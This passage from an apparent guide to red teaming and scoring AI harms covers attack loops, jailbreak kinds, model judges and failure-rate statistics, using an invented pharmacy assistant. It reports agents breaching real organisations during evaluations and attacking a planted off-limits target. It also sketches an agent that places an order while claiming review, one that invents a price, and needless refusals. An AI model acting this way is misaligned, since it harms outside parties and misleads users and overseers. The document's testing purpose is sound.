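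All the attackers were AI models, so the experiment cannot show how people would respond to the same wording. The findings on examples and definitions are weaker than those on detail, because these features came with the original five sets, and other differences between those sets may explain the results. The thousands of replies came from only 45 versions of the instructions, so the smaller differences are less certain than the sample size suggests. The main conclusion probably still holds, since a second, more capable attacker model produced the same patterns. A company that reports few failures of some kind should also publish what it asked its testers to look for.

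A higher success rate does not mean a better exercise, though, because the company would learn very little from a hundred versions of one failure. For a first search, it makes sense to give some testers an open brief and others a narrow one, then compare what they find.

### Recording, repairing and retesting

Testers should record the whole conversation, the system version, the kind of harm, and a severity rating with the reason for it. For an agent, they also need to record its actions and the tools it used. A screenshot of one reply is rarely enough for an engineer to reproduce the problem, particularly because the same request may get a harmless answer the next time.

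Staff then have to sort the findings. Ahmad and colleagues describe checking each one against the company's existing policies. If no policy covers it, staff must decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. They prioritize the most serious findings, using the company's own ranking. Some findings are hard to classify. Testers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can speak, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. This was a nuisance in a voice assistant and could also aid impersonation. OpenAI added protections and a test to detect any departure from the approved voices.

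In many companies, the people who find a failure do not repair it. At Microsoft, for example, the red team reports problems and the product teams fix them. A repair may be extra training, a new filter, tighter permissions or a change to the product's design. Testers then repeat the original attack and try variations on it, because a fix may block one phrasing and leave the weakness in place. They should also try some harmless requests to check whether the system has started refusing them. Microsoft went through several rounds of attack and repair before releasing its small Phi-3 language models.

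Companies can use what red teamers find to build later tests. OpenAI took requests from DALL-E 3's testers, had GPT-4 write many more like them, and turned the result into a repeatable automatic check. Majumdar and colleagues warn that without such follow-up, red teaming is little more than a performance. Outsiders can seldom tell whether companies followed up. In the 2024 review, Feffer and colleagues found that all six exercises exposed risky behaviour and none led to a decision against release, but companies often gave too little detail to show whether they had dealt with the problems.

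### Automated red teaming

A person can write perhaps a few hundred attacks in a day. To try many more, companies have one model attack another, usually in a loop:

1. An attacker model receives a goal, such as getting dangerous medical advice, and writes a request.
2. The system under test replies.
3. A model judge scores the reply, for example from 1 to 10, according to how fully it met the goal.
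4. The attacker sees the reply and the score, revises its request and tries again, until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.

In this version the attacker learns only within one series of attempts. Developers can also train the attacker on the scores, so that it improves at attacking in general. Some kind of learning seems to matter, because in the 2026 experiment on instructions the attacker's first drafts failed, and Feffer and colleagues had to add a loop like this one before they could compare anything.

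Automation lets a company cover far more phrasings, languages and topics, and repeat the search after each repair. It also makes rare failures easier to find. Sending the request from the earlier example 3,000 times, instead of 50, gives about a 95 per cent chance of getting the one-in-1,000 reply at least once. Microsoft has released its own tool, PyRIT, which generates variations on a request, runs attacks and scores the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it helped their team move from fully manual work to manual work supported by automation.

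But an attacker rewarded for success will tend to repeat whatever worked. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people, mostly academics, who make or use collections of attacks. Several pointed out that a large collection may contain many requests that differ by only a few words. Such researchers often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that work, which can be high even when all the successes are much alike. Nineteen of the 22 worked only with single requests, so their tests would miss failures that develop gradually over a long conversation.

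The judge is another weak point. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that model judges do well on simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but less well on medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. If a judge mistakes confident nonsense for dangerous instructions, the attacker will learn to produce it. Eleven of 15 red teamers whom Ren and colleagues asked had high hopes for automation but did not rely on the available tools, which they called inaccurate or a poor fit for their needs. One did use ChatGPT to turn a single piece of misinformation into many variants, and his whole team copied the idea.

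### What testers have found

Besides prompt injection, red teamers use jailbreaks, some of which rely on role play, disguised or encoded text, languages that the safety training covered poorly, or gradual escalation over many turns. They also try to extract private data from a model or corrupt its training data.

Simple attacks often work. Microsoft's red team carried out over 80 operations on more than 100 products from 2021 to October 2024, and it ran more operations than that in 2025 alone. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew eight lessons from the earlier work. Testers should understand what a system can do and where people will use it, and they should not assume that breaking it takes advanced mathematics. Red teaming differs from benchmarking. Automation widens its reach, but human judgement remains crucial. Harmful content is common but hard to measure. Language models worsen old security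 problems and add new ones, and the work is never finished.

The lesson about simple attacks came partly from testing a model that reads both images and text. It usually refused to help with illegal activities when testers asked in writing, but often complied when they put the request in a picture. Real attackers mostly don't use methods that calculate an attack from a model's internal workings, which take a lot of computation and need a level of access that outsiders seldom have.

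Many important failures involve no attacker. Microsoft's testers have played users who had lost a relative, wanted mental health advice or spoke of harming themselves, and examined how a chatbot responded over several turns. To test an image generator, they described people by job, such as a secretary and a boss, without mentioning gender. They generated 50 images for each description and recorded by hand the gender of the person shown in each role. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful reply to an innocent user is probably worse than the same reply to someone who worked to get it, but most research assumes an attacker.

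Human testers seem hardest to replace when harm depends on tone or culture. A program can count refusals, but a person has to notice that a polite reply to someone grieving is cold, or that a joke is insulting in one country and harmless in another. Translating the attacks covers only part of this. When the team tested Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, refusal behavior carried over well to the other three languages, although Microsoft had done the safety training only in English. That is encouraging for widely used languages, but it doesn't show how the models behave in languages with less written material, or whether testers elsewhere would count the same replies as harmful.

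Testing cannot find every failure. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long request will draw it out. They therefore aim to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker. That goal suits fraud fairly well but accidental harm badly, because a customer who gets the wrong dose is not attacking the model.

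### Vague aims and late starts

The best-known criticism of AI red teaming is that the term can mean almost anything. In 2024 Feffer and colleagues examined 104 research papers and six company cases. They found no agreement on what red teaming covers, who should do it or what its results should lead to. Sixty-nine of the papers covered only harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 covered only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as leaks of private data. The researchers wrote that presenting red teaming as the answer to every safety worry verges on "security theater", meaning protection that is mostly for show.

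They do not conclude that companies should stop red teaming. In all six cases, red teamers found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests had apparently missed. Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI, which has good reason to defend the practice, also say that red teaming cannot serve as a complete assessment of risk. The criticism applies most strongly when a company says only that it has "red teamed" a product. The company could at least publish the scope, the testers' backgrounds, the time they had and any major risks they did not examine. Publishing successful attacks would help other attackers, but that does not justify withholding a list of what was not tested.

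Ren and colleagues point out that a company may also ignore or obstruct a good red-teaming exercise. Eleven of the people they interviewed said that red teaming began after the software was complete, and four said that it sometimes came just before public release. A serious finding at that stage means delay and expensive changes. One tester recalled his boss hinting on the fifth day that the defending team ought to win. On a project for AI weather forecasts, testers gained access that let them pause the sensors feeding the system. Managers at first liked the testers' fake disaster warnings as possible social media material, but later became furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

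Elsewhere, red teaming had become just a way to satisfy a regulator. One expert tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand banned terms. An engineer at an online shop said her company aimed to be the second-least compliant in the industry, because it would lose customers if it were the safest and attract attention if it were the worst.

These accounts come from 17 people, all in China, and more than half of them had worked in the field for less than a year. They cannot show how common such pressure is, and China's rules on content make keyword lists more likely there than in some other countries. But the incentive to play down a finding just before a launch exists in other countries too.

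Ren and colleagues want red teamers involved throughout development. Majumdar and colleagues would start earlier, by asking whether the problem needs AI, and continue until the company retires the system. But OpenAI's experience suggests that later changes to the model can make early test results obsolete. It is sensible to question the design early, when it is easy to change, and attack the finished product later. Neither helps much if the person responsible for the launch date can overrule the testers, so testers need a way to take their concerns to someone who isn't responsible for it.

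Outside groups may also widen the range of failures companies look for. Microsoft has formed an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities on six continents. The alliance should add knowledge of places and languages that a central team lacks, but it is not yet clear whether it will change any products.

### When testing does harm

Testers may spend weeks reading violent, sexual or hateful material, some of which they have to invent. Most of the companies in Ren and colleagues' study offered no formal psychological support. One man said that exposure to AI-generated pornography had affected his sex life. Managers at that company gradually moved the work from men to women, whom they thought less likely to quit. Red teams were also often small and junior. On one government project, six inexperienced testers faced 17 senior engineers.

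Ahmad and colleagues recommend informed consent, fair pay and mental health support for testers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say that testers must be able to step away when they need to. Automation reduces people's exposure to disturbing material, but they still label examples of it to train the tools and check what the tools produce. In the 2026 experiment on instructions, the researchers read machine-written accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm.

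In 2026, tests also harmed people outside the companies running them. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations it had set up wrongly. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

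Agents make such accidents more likely because a failed test can now lead to an action against someone else's computer, not just an offensive reply on a tester's screen. Microsoft's 2026 report accordingly includes pre-release testing among the stages that need guardrails, monitoring and a response plan. A company testing an agent should know what the agent can reach and who can switch it off.

### The pharmacy chain's search

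Suppose the invented pharmacy chain tests first for unsafe dose advice, the harm at the top of its register. It sets up a copy of the full assistant with made-up customer records and no connection to real orders. The testers are two of the chain's pharmacists, a security specialist and several people who look after relatives at home. The chain tells some of them to look for dose errors and lets the rest try whatever they like.

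The assistant answers obvious questions well. When a pharmacist testing it asks how much of a painkiller she can take, it gives the dose on the leaflet. She then poses as a carer and says her elderly father has already had the maximum dose and is still in pain. The assistant replies sympathetically and suggests a further dose. She used no jailbreak or other technical trick, and a worried daughter could easily write the same message.

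She saves the whole conversation and repeats it from the start several times. The unsafe advice appears in only some attempts. Her colleague checks it against official medicine information and confirms that it could cause serious injury, so the finding goes to the top of the list. The chain cannot retrain the model, but its staff can read the instructions they wrote for the assistant. One line tells it to treat carers as knowledgeable partners and avoid sending them elsewhere. Someone presumably added it to make the service more welcoming.

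The chain rewrites that line, requires the assistant to check official dose limits, and has it refer anyone who has reached the maximum to a pharmacist. It also reports the failure to the model's developer. The testers then try the original conversation again with different wording, other medicines, and carers of children as well as parents. They also ask ordinary questions as carers, to check whether the assistant now refuses to discuss anyone but the customer. The unsafe advice does not reappear, but the assistant handles 200,000 conversations a week, so a few dozen retests cannot show whether the failure has gone or only become rarer.

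## Building a test that scores a harm

To check its repair, the pharmacy chain needs a test that it can run on hundreds of conversations and score the same way each time. The hardest part is deciding what to count as unsafe, since two pharmacists may disagree about the same reply.

### From a worry to a number

Social scientists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as democracy or media bias. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) borrow their four-level framework: a background concept, a precise definition of it (the "systematized concept"), the instruments that apply the definition, and the resulting measurements.

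The background concept is everything people might mean by "unsafe dose advice". It could include an overdose, a dose too weak to work, a dangerous mixture of medicines, or a correct answer so confusing that the customer takes the wrong amount. The chain has to narrow this to something that a reader can spot in a reply. It might decide that a reply is harmful if it does any of the following:

- states or accepts a single dose, interval or daily total beyond the official limit for the person described
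- accepts a combination of medicines that official information says to avoid
- fails to advise against taking more when the customer reports having reached the maximum

Wallach and colleagues call such observable features "indicators." A complete definition also states how the indicators combine. To measure text that demeans social groups, for example, they count patterns such as comparing a group to animals and add up the counts. Adding would work badly for the pharmacy, because a reply with three slight errors would score as more harmful than a reply with one fatal error. The chain therefore counts a reply as harmful if it shows any one indicator. Its definition also leaves out doses that are too low, which it can list as a separate harm.

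The instruments are the tools for applying the definition of the harm: guidelines for the people who label replies, instructions for a model judge, and a rule for turning labels into a total. The measurements are the resulting numbers, such as "12 per cent of replies".

Keeping the definition separate from the instruments lets more people challenge the definition. A pharmacist or a carer can object that the list omits something without reading any code, while an engineer can check whether the judge follows the list. Wallach and colleagues criticise AI test builders for often going straight from the background concept to the instrument. For example, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, came with only broad definitions, so crowdworkers had to decide whether a factually true generalisation counted as a stereotype. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado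 Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found a similar problem. Five papers developed their own definition of harmfulness, 23 gave none, and most of the others took one from earlier work or left the definition to the model that did the scoring.

People skip this step partly because it is slow. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could write the first draft of the definition. They asked the model for sentence patterns with slots, and lists of what could fill each slot. One pattern for hate-based rhetoric was text that mentions a target group and expresses hatred towards it, with lists of possible groups and kinds of expression, such as slurs. The pharmacy's equivalent might be a reply that accepts a particular dosing error for a particular medicine and type of patient.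 The lists of errors, medicines and patients would also serve as a plan for what to test.

Agarwal and colleagues tried two methods of drafting definitions with OpenAI's o3 model. One used a single instruction, while in the other the model reviewed literature, played a panel of experts, then drafted and criticised a definition over several rounds. One expert spent about 15 hours scoring the definitions of hate-based rhetoric, and another did the same for "digital empathy". For hate-based rhetoric, the definitions from both methods scored 1 out of 5 for clarity, as did one that the researchers had adapted from a published paper. For digital empathy, the definition from the single instruction scored 4, the one from the multi-round method scored 1 and the published one scored 2. These scores cannot show which method is better, because only one expert scored each concept and both experts were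 co-authors. They do suggest that a model's draft needs a lot of editing, and that definitions from published research may too.

*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) explores how community members can help write a definition that a model judge can apply to pictures.

### Validity and reliability

A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. It is reliable if it gives similar results when someone repeats it under similar conditions. A judge that flagged every reply containing a figure in milligrams would be reliable, but it wouldn't distinguish unsafe doses from safe ones. Truong and colleagues argue that nobody should use an invalid test, however reliable, practical or convenient it is.

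No answer key exists for a concept like this, so Wallach and colleagues suggest looking for evidence of validity in seven ways. In the dose test, they might expose problems like these:

| Kind of validity | Question | A problem it might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the definition and scoring look reasonable? | A pharmacist notices that nothing covers children's doses, which depend on weight |
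| Content | Does the definition cover the important parts of the concept and nothing else, and do the instruments follow it? | A coding error leaves dangerous combinations out of the total |
| Convergent | Do the results resemble those of another trusted test of the same thing? | Pharmacists scoring by hand find half as many failures |
| Discriminant | Do the results differ from those of tests for other things? | The scores mostly track how brusque the replies are |
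| Hypothesis | Do the results confirm what is already known? | The old version of the assistant, which gave carers unsafe advice, gets a perfect score |
| Predictive | Do the results predict related events outside the test? | Versions with worse scores do not lead to more corrections by pharmacists |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the test? | Staff improve the score by making the assistant refuse every question about doses |

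Wallach and colleagues want stronger evidence that a test works when more depends on its result, and they want the test checked again whenever someone uses it in a new setting. For example, a dose test that works for a shop selling painkillers may not work for a hospital pharmacy.

### Choosing the test cases

The chain also has to decide which conversations to test. Its pharmacists can write cases based on mistakes they have seen at the counter. These will be medically precise, but a few pharmacists can write only a limited number, and they may ask clearer questions than customers do. A language model can turn each case into hundreds of variations by changing the medicines, ages and spellings, although many may be near-duplicates. Conversations from real use contain typing errors, half-remembered medicine names and irrelevant details that are often missing from the other two sources. But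 the chain needs a lawful way to use customers' health information, and even a large sample may contain very few examples of a rare harm.

The chain may deliberately include a larger share of carers in its test cases than it has among its customers, so that it has enough of them to study, but the overall failure rate will then differ from the one customers experience. As in the retests, the set also needs ordinary questions to catch needless refusals. Withholding some cases from the staff who write the assistant's instructions is wise, because they might otherwise fix those exact conversations and little else.

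A case can be a single request, a fixed dialogue or a conversation with a simulated user. Single requests are quick to run and easy to repeat, but testers cannot use them to see how the assistant responds when a carer who has been told to wait four hours replies that her father is crying with pain. In a fixed dialogue, testers supply several turns in advance and score only the next reply. Every version of the assistant receives the same turns, so versions are easier to compare. However, the assistant's earlier replies in the script may come from an old version, and a conversation with the new one might never have reached that point.

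Another language model can play the user and respond to what the assistant writes. This is closer to real use than a fixed conversation, but each run produces a different conversation, so a difference between two versions of the assistant may be due to the simulated user. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks use fixed conversations that resemble difficult ones from real use, while its dynamic mental health tests use a simulated user who reacts to the model over several turns. A simulated user suits mental health tests because each reply may look acceptable alone while the conversation as a whole makes the user worse.

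### Scoring what an agent does

An agent's final message may not match what it did, so a test that scores only the message can pass an agent that acted harmfully. Suppose the pharmacy chain lets its assistant reorder medicines, and a customer asks for more sleeping pills a week early. The assistant replies, as the chain wants, that a pharmacist will review the request, but it has already placed the order.

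Testers therefore need the trace, a record of each tool the agent used, what it sent and what came back. They also need to check what changed in the test environment, in this case whether the order exists. An agent may try to place the order and fail because the system requires a pharmacist's approval. The customer is safe, but the model still attempted something it should not have done, and another product built on the same model may lack that safeguard. If testers score the attempt and the outcome separately, the chain can tell whether the model behaved well or a safeguard stopped it.

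### Microsoft's 2023 pipeline and ASSERT

Microsoft had automated much of this work by 2023. *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms* (Magooda, Helyar and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline in which one language model plays the user and another labels the replies. For each harm, experts write templates that describe a person and a task, with gaps for details such as the topic. The user model follows a completed template as it talks to the system under test. GPT-4 then labels each conversation according to written guidelines that define the harm, give examples, and set a rule for what counts as a defect. For violent content, the rule might be a severity of 7 or more on a ten-point scale. The share of conversations that count as defects is called the defect rate.

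To check the labelling, the team had people and GPT-4 each score 266 answers from 1 to 5 for how well the supplied documents supported them. The scores matched exactly in 60 per cent of cases and came within one point in 80.5 per cent. Two raters who picked scores evenly at random would come within one point 52 per cent of the time, so the second figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. The team had not yet measured how often two people agreed, so it had no standard for judging GPT-4's result.

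Magooda and colleagues warn that a defect rate of zero means only that the system failed none of the current test cases. They also treat similar scores as a possible sign of a fault in the test. When two of their three anonymous models reproduced songs, books and news at identical rates, they suggested that the test set might need to be larger or better.

Several of the same people later worked on ASSERT, short for Adaptive Spec-driven Scoring for Evaluation and Regression Testing. Microsoft (2026) announced this open-source tool at its Build conference in June. The 2023 pipeline depended on experts to supply the definitions, whereas ASSERT can draft them. As Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* explains, it works as follows:

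1. A language model expands a written requirement into a detailed definition, following the approach of Agarwal and colleagues.
2. The tool converts the definition into a list of permitted and forbidden behaviours, which developers and policy experts can edit.
3. It generates single requests or longer conversations, both harmless and adversarial, and spreads them across conditions that the developer chooses, such as the type of user or the tools available.
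4. It runs these cases on the product and records the traces.
5. A model judge labels each trace, gives a reason, and cites the relevant policy and the turn or action that justified the label.

Microsoft demonstrates ASSERT on an agent that plans holidays with five tools. If the itinerary contains a flight price that no search returned, the agent invented it. A developer could see this in the trace, though the traveller could not tell. Across five scenarios, the agent wrongly refused in two and broke a policy in three. Five scenarios are far too few to estimate either rate, but the example shows why a single overall score can mislead. A developer who saw only "unsafe" might make the agent more cautious, so that it wrongly refused more often.

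Microsoft compared ASSERT with a simpler in-house method on five behaviours and three models. ASSERT's test sets covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour and contained about half as many cases where every model behaved the same way. Across more than ten concepts, the model judges typically agreed with human labellers 80 to 90 per cent of the time, while two humans agreed with each other about 90 per cent of the time. Microsoft cautions that vague requirements still produce vague tests, that simulated conversations can miss failures found only in real use, and that judges are less reliable on subtle or specialised distinctions. Dose advice is a specialised subject, so the pharmacy chain should not assume that its judge would do as well.

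### Human labels and disagreement

Companies usually check a model judge against human labels, so the quality of those labels limits what the check can show. Labellers need written guidelines with examples and counterexamples, some training, and a pilot round to find instructions that they interpret differently. They also need to know the subject. When Wan and colleagues labelled replies to harmful requests, they found that someone with programming experience could tell whether code would work but might accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. The pharmacy chain would want pharmacists to judge whether a dose is correct, and perhaps carers to judge whether the answer is clear to them.

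Many harms are matters of degree, so labellers often use a severity scale. Its levels should describe consequences that people can recognise. A 1 might be an error unlikely to matter, a 2 an error that calls for a pharmacist's advice, and a 3 an error that could cause serious injury. To calculate a failure rate, the company must choose a cutoff, which can change the result a good deal. In one of Wan and colleagues' tests, a model judge rated replies from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or higher as harmful gave a rate of 4.6 per cent, while counting only 5s gave 1.3 per cent.

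Labellers can disagree because one was careless, the instructions were unclear, or both answers are reasonable. Suppose the assistant writes, "You can take another tablet in four hours." One pharmacist labels this harmful because it does not mention the daily maximum, while another labels it safe because the maximum is printed on the packet. A majority vote would give the reply a single label and hide the fact that the chain still needs to decide whether the assistant may rely on the packet.

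In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose asking labellers to mark every answer they consider reasonable, instead of forcing them to pick one. If ten pharmacists think "harmful" and "safe" are both defensible but choose "safe" when they have to decide, their labels will look the same as those of ten pharmacists who saw no problem at all. The researchers prove that forced choices alone cannot distinguish the two groups, even if the labellers make no mistakes. Adding a "maybe" option, with instructions to use it whenever both answers are reasonable, also solves the problem.

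The number of people who rate each item also matters. In the researchers' simulations, a decision based on one person's rating differed from that of the whole population of raters for 30 per cent of items. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of model judge more than any other change the researchers tried. The size of the effect may differ with real people, but a second and third rating for each item in a small sample are probably worth paying for.

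### Model judges

People can't read every reply in a large test, so companies use models as judges to do most of the labelling. But Haldar and Hockenmaier, in *Rating Roulette*, found that judges gave the same replies different scores on different runs, with ratings "almost arbitrary in the worst case". Running a judge several times on the same replies is an easy way to detect this inconsistency.

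A judge can also consistently apply the wrong standard. Wan and colleagues tested how much the choice of scoring method affects an attack success rate. They took 520 harmful requests from a widely used collection and tried two published attacks on two older open models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, which produced 2,080 replies. They scored these replies with eight published methods: a search for phrases of refusal, three classifiers trained to detect unsafe content, and four sets of instructions for GPT-4o. One of the researchers also labelled the 1,040 replies to one of the attacks by hand.

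That attack succeeded 4.2 per cent of the time on Llama 2 and 5.0 per cent on Llama 3, according to the human labels. The eight methods gave figures from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent. They all agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, mostly because these were plainly harmless. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that the human had labelled harmful.

The scoring method could change which model looked safer. One classifier, from a benchmark called HarmBench, rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable than Llama 3 (4.4 against 1.9 per cent), though the difference could have been due to chance. OpenAI's moderation classifier rated Llama 3 as more vulnerable (7.7 against 3.5 per cent). The HarmBench classifier missed many replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake news, while OpenAI's flagged dozens of refusals, apparently because they mentioned bombs or weapons. Larger differences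 were more robust, since all eight methods rated the other attack as far more successful on both models.

Some of the disagreement came from different definitions of success. A scorer can check whether the model did what the attacker requested, or whether the reply could cause harm. Llama 3 answered one request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two classifiers flagged it as violent, while two other scorers treated it as a parody. The human labeller applied different rules to different subjects. A reply about weapons or hacking counted as harmful if it gave steps, even if they would not work, while a fake news story counted only if it could do damage.

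Another person might have written a different rule, and the study had only one human labeller. Its exact rates also apply only to old models and one set of English requests. The broader finding is easier to trust because the replies were identical and only the scoring changed. Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers define what they count as harm, check the judge on a small sample labelled by people, and report its instructions, version and cutoff. Anyone comparing two models should also consider using more than one scoring method.

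Even checking model judges against human labellers can lead to choosing the wrong judge. If an item could reasonably be labelled either way, and the labellers choose "safe" while a model chooses "harmful", forcing a single choice makes them seem to disagree more than they do. Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks in the final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Judges selected by the usual forced-choice checks performed up to 31 per cent worse than those selected by the researchers' method.

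An example from the earlier version shows how this can happen. The researchers used online comments that people had rated as very toxic, toxic, or "not toxic or hard to say". Nobody knew how many raters who chose the last option would also have accepted "toxic", and which model was the best judge depended on that number. If none would have, Claude Sonnet 3.5 matched people's decisions on 61 per cent of comments, and Mistral Small on only 6 per cent. If 40 per cent would have, Mistral Small matched them on every comment and Claude on 42 per cent.

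### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose the pharmacy chain has settled its definition and wants to use a model judge. It picks 200 of the assistant's replies at random from its test, and a pharmacist and the judge label them separately:

| | Pharmacist: harmful | Pharmacist: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Judge: safe | 8 | 160 | 168 |
| Total | 24 | 176 | 200 |

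The judge and the pharmacist agree on 176 of the 200 replies, or 88 per cent. But most replies are safe, so they would often agree even if their labels were unrelated. The judge labels 16 per cent of replies harmful and the pharmacist 12 per cent. By chance alone, both would label 0.16 × 0.12 = 1.9 per cent of replies harmful and 0.84 × 0.88 = 73.9 per cent safe, for a total agreement of 75.8 per cent.

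A measure called Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.88 − 0.758) / (1 − 0.758) ≈ 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so this judge is about halfway between the two. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI's moderation classifier agreed with the human on 92 per cent of replies (all but 80 of 1,040), yet its kappa was 0.21. Agreement figures like the 80 to 90 per cent reported for ASSERT are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the replies were harmful.

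Because kappa does not show which kind of mistake the judge makes, the chain needs two other figures. Sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, here 16 of 24, or 0.667. Specificity is the share of safe replies that it passes, here 160 of 176, or 0.909. Both treat the pharmacist's label as the truth. The chain can only calculate them if the pharmacist also reads replies that the judge passed, because otherwise she would never see the eight harmful ones it missed.

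The chain now runs 600 new conversations, and the judge flags 72 replies, or 12 per cent. Some of these are false alarms. A judge with a specificity of 0.909 wrongly flags about 9 per cent of safe replies, so it would flag about 55 of the 600 even if none were harmful. If *r* is the true share of harmful replies, the share flagged should be

flagged share = *r* × sensitivity + (1 − *r*) × (1 − specificity).

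The first part is the harmful replies that the judge catches, and the second is the safe ones that it flags by mistake. Solving for *r* gives

*r* = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
= (0.12 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.667 + 0.909 − 1),

or about 5.1 per cent before rounding the inputs. This is less than half of what the judge reported. It corresponds to about 30 harmful replies, of which the judge would catch 20 and miss 10, and it would wrongly flag 52 safe ones.

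The 600 conversations are a sample, so another 600 would give a slightly different result. The standard error of the flagged share, a measure of how much it varies between samples, is the square root of 0.12 × 0.88 / 600, or about 1.3 percentage points. A 95 per cent range extends about two standard errors, or 2.6 points, either way. The correction divides by 0.576, the formula's denominator, which widens that margin to 4.5 points. The corrected rate therefore has a range of roughly 0.5 to 9.6 per cent.

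That range treats the judge's sensitivity and specificity as exact, but the chain estimated them from 200 replies, only 24 of them harmful. Allowing for this uncertainty as well would widen the range to between zero and about 14 per cent. The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new replies, which may not be true if the assistant now words its advice differently. The formula can even give an impossible answer. If the judge had flagged only 48 of the 600 replies, the corrected rate would have been about −2 per cent.

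A related method, prediction-powered inference, also uses a sample labelled by both people and a model to correct the model's results. Guerdan and colleagues point out that this method usually treats one human rating per item as the truth, so it inherits any bias in how people were asked to choose. No correction can fix a poor definition or careless labels. For the pharmacy chain, the most useful next step is for the pharmacist to label another 200 replies, which would narrow the full range more than running another 1,000 test conversations.

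## Calculating failure rates and reading them

Once the pharmacy chain has labels it trusts, it can calculate a failure rate. If *x* of *n* replies are harmful, the failure rate is *f* = *x*/*n* and the safe rate is 1 − *f*. Companies publish both, and the choice changes how a result looks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23 per cent of automated prompt injection attacks and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, resisted 99.79 per cent. The safe rate rose by less than four percentage points, while the failure rate, here the share of attacks that succeeded, fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent, or by a factor of about 18.

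The main numbers in system cards each leave something out:

| Number | How to calculate it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | Harmful replies or actions ÷ all test cases | How severe the failures were and which cases produced them |
| Safe rate | 1 − failure rate | Large relative changes near 100%, and useless replies that count as safe |
| Over-refusal rate | Harmless requests refused or needlessly hedged ÷ all harmless requests in the test | How many real users the product turns away |
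| Attack success within *k* attempts | Harmful goals achieved at least once in *k* attempts ÷ all goals tried | Whether a few goals always succeed or all of them occasionally do |
| Gap between groups | Failure rate for one group − failure rate for another | Whether both groups get poor service |

The method that the chain used for its judge's results gives an approximate 95 per cent range for any rate from a sample:

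*f* ± 1.96 × √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*).

Twelve failures in 600 replies is a rate of 2 per cent, with a margin of error of 1.1 percentage points. Small tests have much wider margins. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports a test using long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model behaved appropriately throughout 60 per cent of them, compared with 54 per cent for its predecessor, Mythos 5. Both figures have a margin of 14 points, so the apparent improvement could easily be due to chance.

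### Zero failures

The formula is no use when a test finds no failures, because it then gives a margin of zero. Suppose that the invented pharmacy chain repairs its assistant, and pharmacists read 600 new replies about doses without finding an unsafe one. If the true failure rate were *f*, the chance of 600 safe replies in a row would be (1 − *f*)⁶⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

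*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/600) ≈ 0.5 per cent.

When a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate. If 20,000 of the chain's 200,000 weekly conversations are about doses, a rate of 0.5 per cent would mean 100 unsafe replies a week. The real number may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot rule out 100. To bring the limit down to ten a week, the pharmacists would have to read about 6,000 replies and find nothing wrong.

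Even this assumes that the 600 replies are independent and that the questions resemble what customers ask. The chain might instead have written only 30 scenarios and run each 20 times. If each scenario either always fails or never fails, the 600 replies would count as only 30 independent observations, and the upper limit would rise to about 9.5 per cent.

One of OpenAI's tests for Astra had the same limitation. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target, which they were not supposed to attack, in the surrounding test system. At the highest reasoning setting and without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4 per cent of cases, while Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary, since the test involved just two planted services. More runs would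 tighten the statistical limit for those two services but would not show whether Astra would attack others.

### Averages and gaps

Anthropic's main test of single harmful requests covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without any product instructions, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless reply 94.67 per cent of the time, compared with 96.34 per cent for Claude Opus 5, the company's previous release. An average near 94.7 per cent could come from similar scores in all 16 areas or, if the areas were of equal size, from scores of 99 per cent in 15 areas and 30 per cent in one.

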